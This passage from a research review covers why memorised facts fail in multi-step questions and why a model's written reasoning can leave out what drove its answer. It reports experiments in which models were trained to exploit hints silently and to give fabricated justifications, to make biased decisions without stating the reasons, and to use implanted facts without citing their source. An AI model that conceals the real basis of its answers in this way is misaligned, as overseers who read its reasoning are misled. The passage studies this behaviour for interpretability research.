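A new answer can also fail to carry over into reasoning when there is no old answer to compete with it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on facts from biomedical and academic databases. Before fine-tuning, the models correctly answered at most 6% of the questions about these facts.

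In a chaining task, the model had to combine two of the facts. For example, it learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in embryos. This question did not appear in training, and answering it correctly normally requires linking "embryo" to "IGFBP3" and then "IGFBP3" to "mecasermin".

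After training on 1,000 facts, the models could recite nearly all of them but answered few of the chaining questions.

| Model | Single facts | Chaining | Chaining with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% |

Written steps help because the model can write "IGFBP3" and then answer a question close to one it has memorised. If it recalled each fact equally well in this setting, accuracy would be about 99%. Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring, which counted responses without the label "Answer:" as wrong, but recall probably also depends on how the question is worded.

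The same three models did much better on a second task, which asked what two entities have in common, such as the protein that carries both acitretin and propiolactone. Their accuracy without written steps was 77% to 80%. But the answer, albumin (ALB), is also the memorised answer for each drug separately, so a model can often succeed by recalling one fact. A seemingly multi-step question is a good test only if no single memorised answer solves it.

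In separate experiments, Dai and colleagues trained models on only the facts needed for one question. With LoRA, the four models they tested memorised these facts after about 10 or 11 epochs (passes through the training data) but had learned to answer only 30% to 33% of the chaining questions by epoch 30. When a model did learn to answer a chaining question, it took five to six epochs more than memorising the facts. Someone who stopped training as soon as the direct answers were correct would often have missed this later learning.

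### Moving a fact between layers

To find out why the facts failed to carry over, the researchers used a method they call self-patching. They ran the fine-tuned model on the chaining question and copied the residual vectors at the first entity, such as "embryo", from one layer to another. This is activation patching in which the vectors come from the same model and prompt they are patched into, so the patch adds no outside facts.

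The researchers tried patching vectors between every pair of layers. When they used the best pair for each question, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the chaining questions rose from 11.4% to 54.2%. The most effective patches moved vectors from early or late layers into the middle layers. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model has the fact, but not in a form that the middle layers can use for the second step, which would mean that the changed answer doesn't carry over into reasoning.

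The 54.2% is an inflated measure of how well the patch works. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so there are 1,296 combinations of source and target layers, and a question counted as recovered if any of them gave the right answer. A control that patched in a vector from an unrelated question raised accuracy to 18.4%, but it searched only the 36 combinations in which source and target were the same layer, so it had far fewer chances to succeed.

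Other results support the account without relying entirely on this comparison. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorised the facts but never learned to answer the chaining question, patching at the entity succeeded 64% of the time on average, compared with 14% at a random position. When the researchers took the vector from the simple question about the first fact instead of the chaining question, the same pairs of layers tended to work, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two sets of results.

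Even so, a patch could succeed for reasons other than where the fact was stored, because it also changes how much processing a vector receives. Copying a vector from layer 27 into layer 18 makes layers 19 to 27 process it a second time, which may let the model complete a step it would otherwise run out of layers to finish. Copying an early vector into a later layer removes what the layers in between had added, which could also help.

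A training experiment avoids choosing the best patch for each question. While the model learned the individual facts, the researchers also trained its middle-layer vector at the entity to resemble the one from a later layer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the added penalty was

$$\frac{\lVert h_{18} - h_{27} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_{27} \rVert^2},$$

averaged over the entity's tokens, with layer 27 held fixed as the target. This raised chaining accuracy from 9.6% to 18.7% without any patching at test time. Accuracy also rose in the three other models, though only from 8.9% to 10.6% in the smallest Llama. Applying the penalty just before the entity did not help.

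This is good evidence that the internal form of a memorised fact affects whether the model can use it, but weaker evidence that the fact was already present in a late layer. In pilot runs on Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 11's representation towards layer 18's worked about as well as the reverse (15.3% and 15.9%), so simply keeping the entity's representation similar across the middle layers may help. More than 80% of the chaining questions also remained unsolved.

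If the tiger-trained model failed the question about continents, we therefore couldn't conclude that its last layers were overriding "cheetah". It might have learned "tiger" in a form that works for the direct question but not as an intermediate step. An answer of "Africa" would be better evidence that the old fact was still in use, provided the base model could answer that question reliably.

### Reasoning text that leaves out the cause

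A model can learn to base its answer on something it never writes down, so checking whether its written reasoning mentions the implanted fact may not show whether the model used it. Singhal and Kumar produced an extreme example in *Believe it or Not* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly titled work by Slocum and colleagues.

Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B to silently exploit hints in multiple-choice questions. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without them. Its written reasoning never mentioned the hints and instead gave a plausible but fabricated justification. Someone reading only that reasoning could not tell that most of the model's success depended on the hints.

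To look for the change inside the model, the researchers used transcoders, which approximate a model's MLP computations with a set of simpler features. The transcoders had been fitted on the original model, so places where they fitted the fine-tuned model poorly might contain new computation. The mismatch was concentrated in layers 20 to 23, near the end of the network.

This location does not show that the model first reached an honest answer and then overrode it. Training also changed the response format, and the part of the mismatch specific to hints was about a tenth as large as the total change. The pattern was nearly the same for correct and incorrect hints (correlation 0.971). Singhal and Kumar take this as proof of a concealment mechanism that doesn't depend on the hint's content, but format changes common to both conditions could produce the same correlation.

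A model can learn to rely on hints without mentioning them, even when training doesn't reward it for hiding them. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) rewarded the same kind of model only for correct answers to arithmetic problems. Each problem came with a guess attributed to a Stanford professor, which was correct 75% of the time. As training went on, the model followed wrong guesses much more often but rarely mentioned them. Similarly, *Do models say what they learn?*, which its researchers describe as incomplete, found that a model trained to make biased loan decisions rarely gave the applicant's nationality or gender as a reason.

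The prompt can affect the answer either through the written reasoning or directly, since the positions that produce the answer can attend to both. Jia and colleagues tested which route mattered more by changing the hint either in the prompt or in the reasoning, then measuring how far each change shifted the answer probabilities. With $D$ for the size of the shift, measured by KL divergence, their score was

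$$\frac{D_{\text{reasoning}} - D_{\text{prompt}}}{D_{\text{reasoning}} + D_{\text{prompt}}}.$$

If changing the prompt shifts the answer by 0.3 and changing the reasoning shifts it by 0.1, the score is −0.5. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the score became increasingly negative, meaning the answer came to depend more on the prompt than on the written reasoning. The reasoning could stay plausible throughout because nothing forced the answer to depend on it.

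The models mentioned the hints more often in their reasoning when only the reasoning positions contributed directly to the weight updates. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints at test time. The model was about as likely to follow a wrong hint after the modified training as after standard training. But when it followed one, its reasoning usually showed signs of the hint, which was much less common after standard training.

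However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning which leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model might use the calculation it writes down and also give some weight to the hint. To test this, researchers need to change the calculation and the hint separately, as in the arithmetic experiment.

Training a model to hide the source of a belief creates the same difficulty for tests of implanted facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained one model to accept any fact placed inside a special tag. On simple questions about facts it hadn't seen in training, the share of responses that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming its source in the response or reasoning, raised the score again. But the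 model still gave up its false facts more easily under pressure than models fine-tuned on each fact separately. The researchers caution that a high score may no longer indicate a deeper belief after such training.
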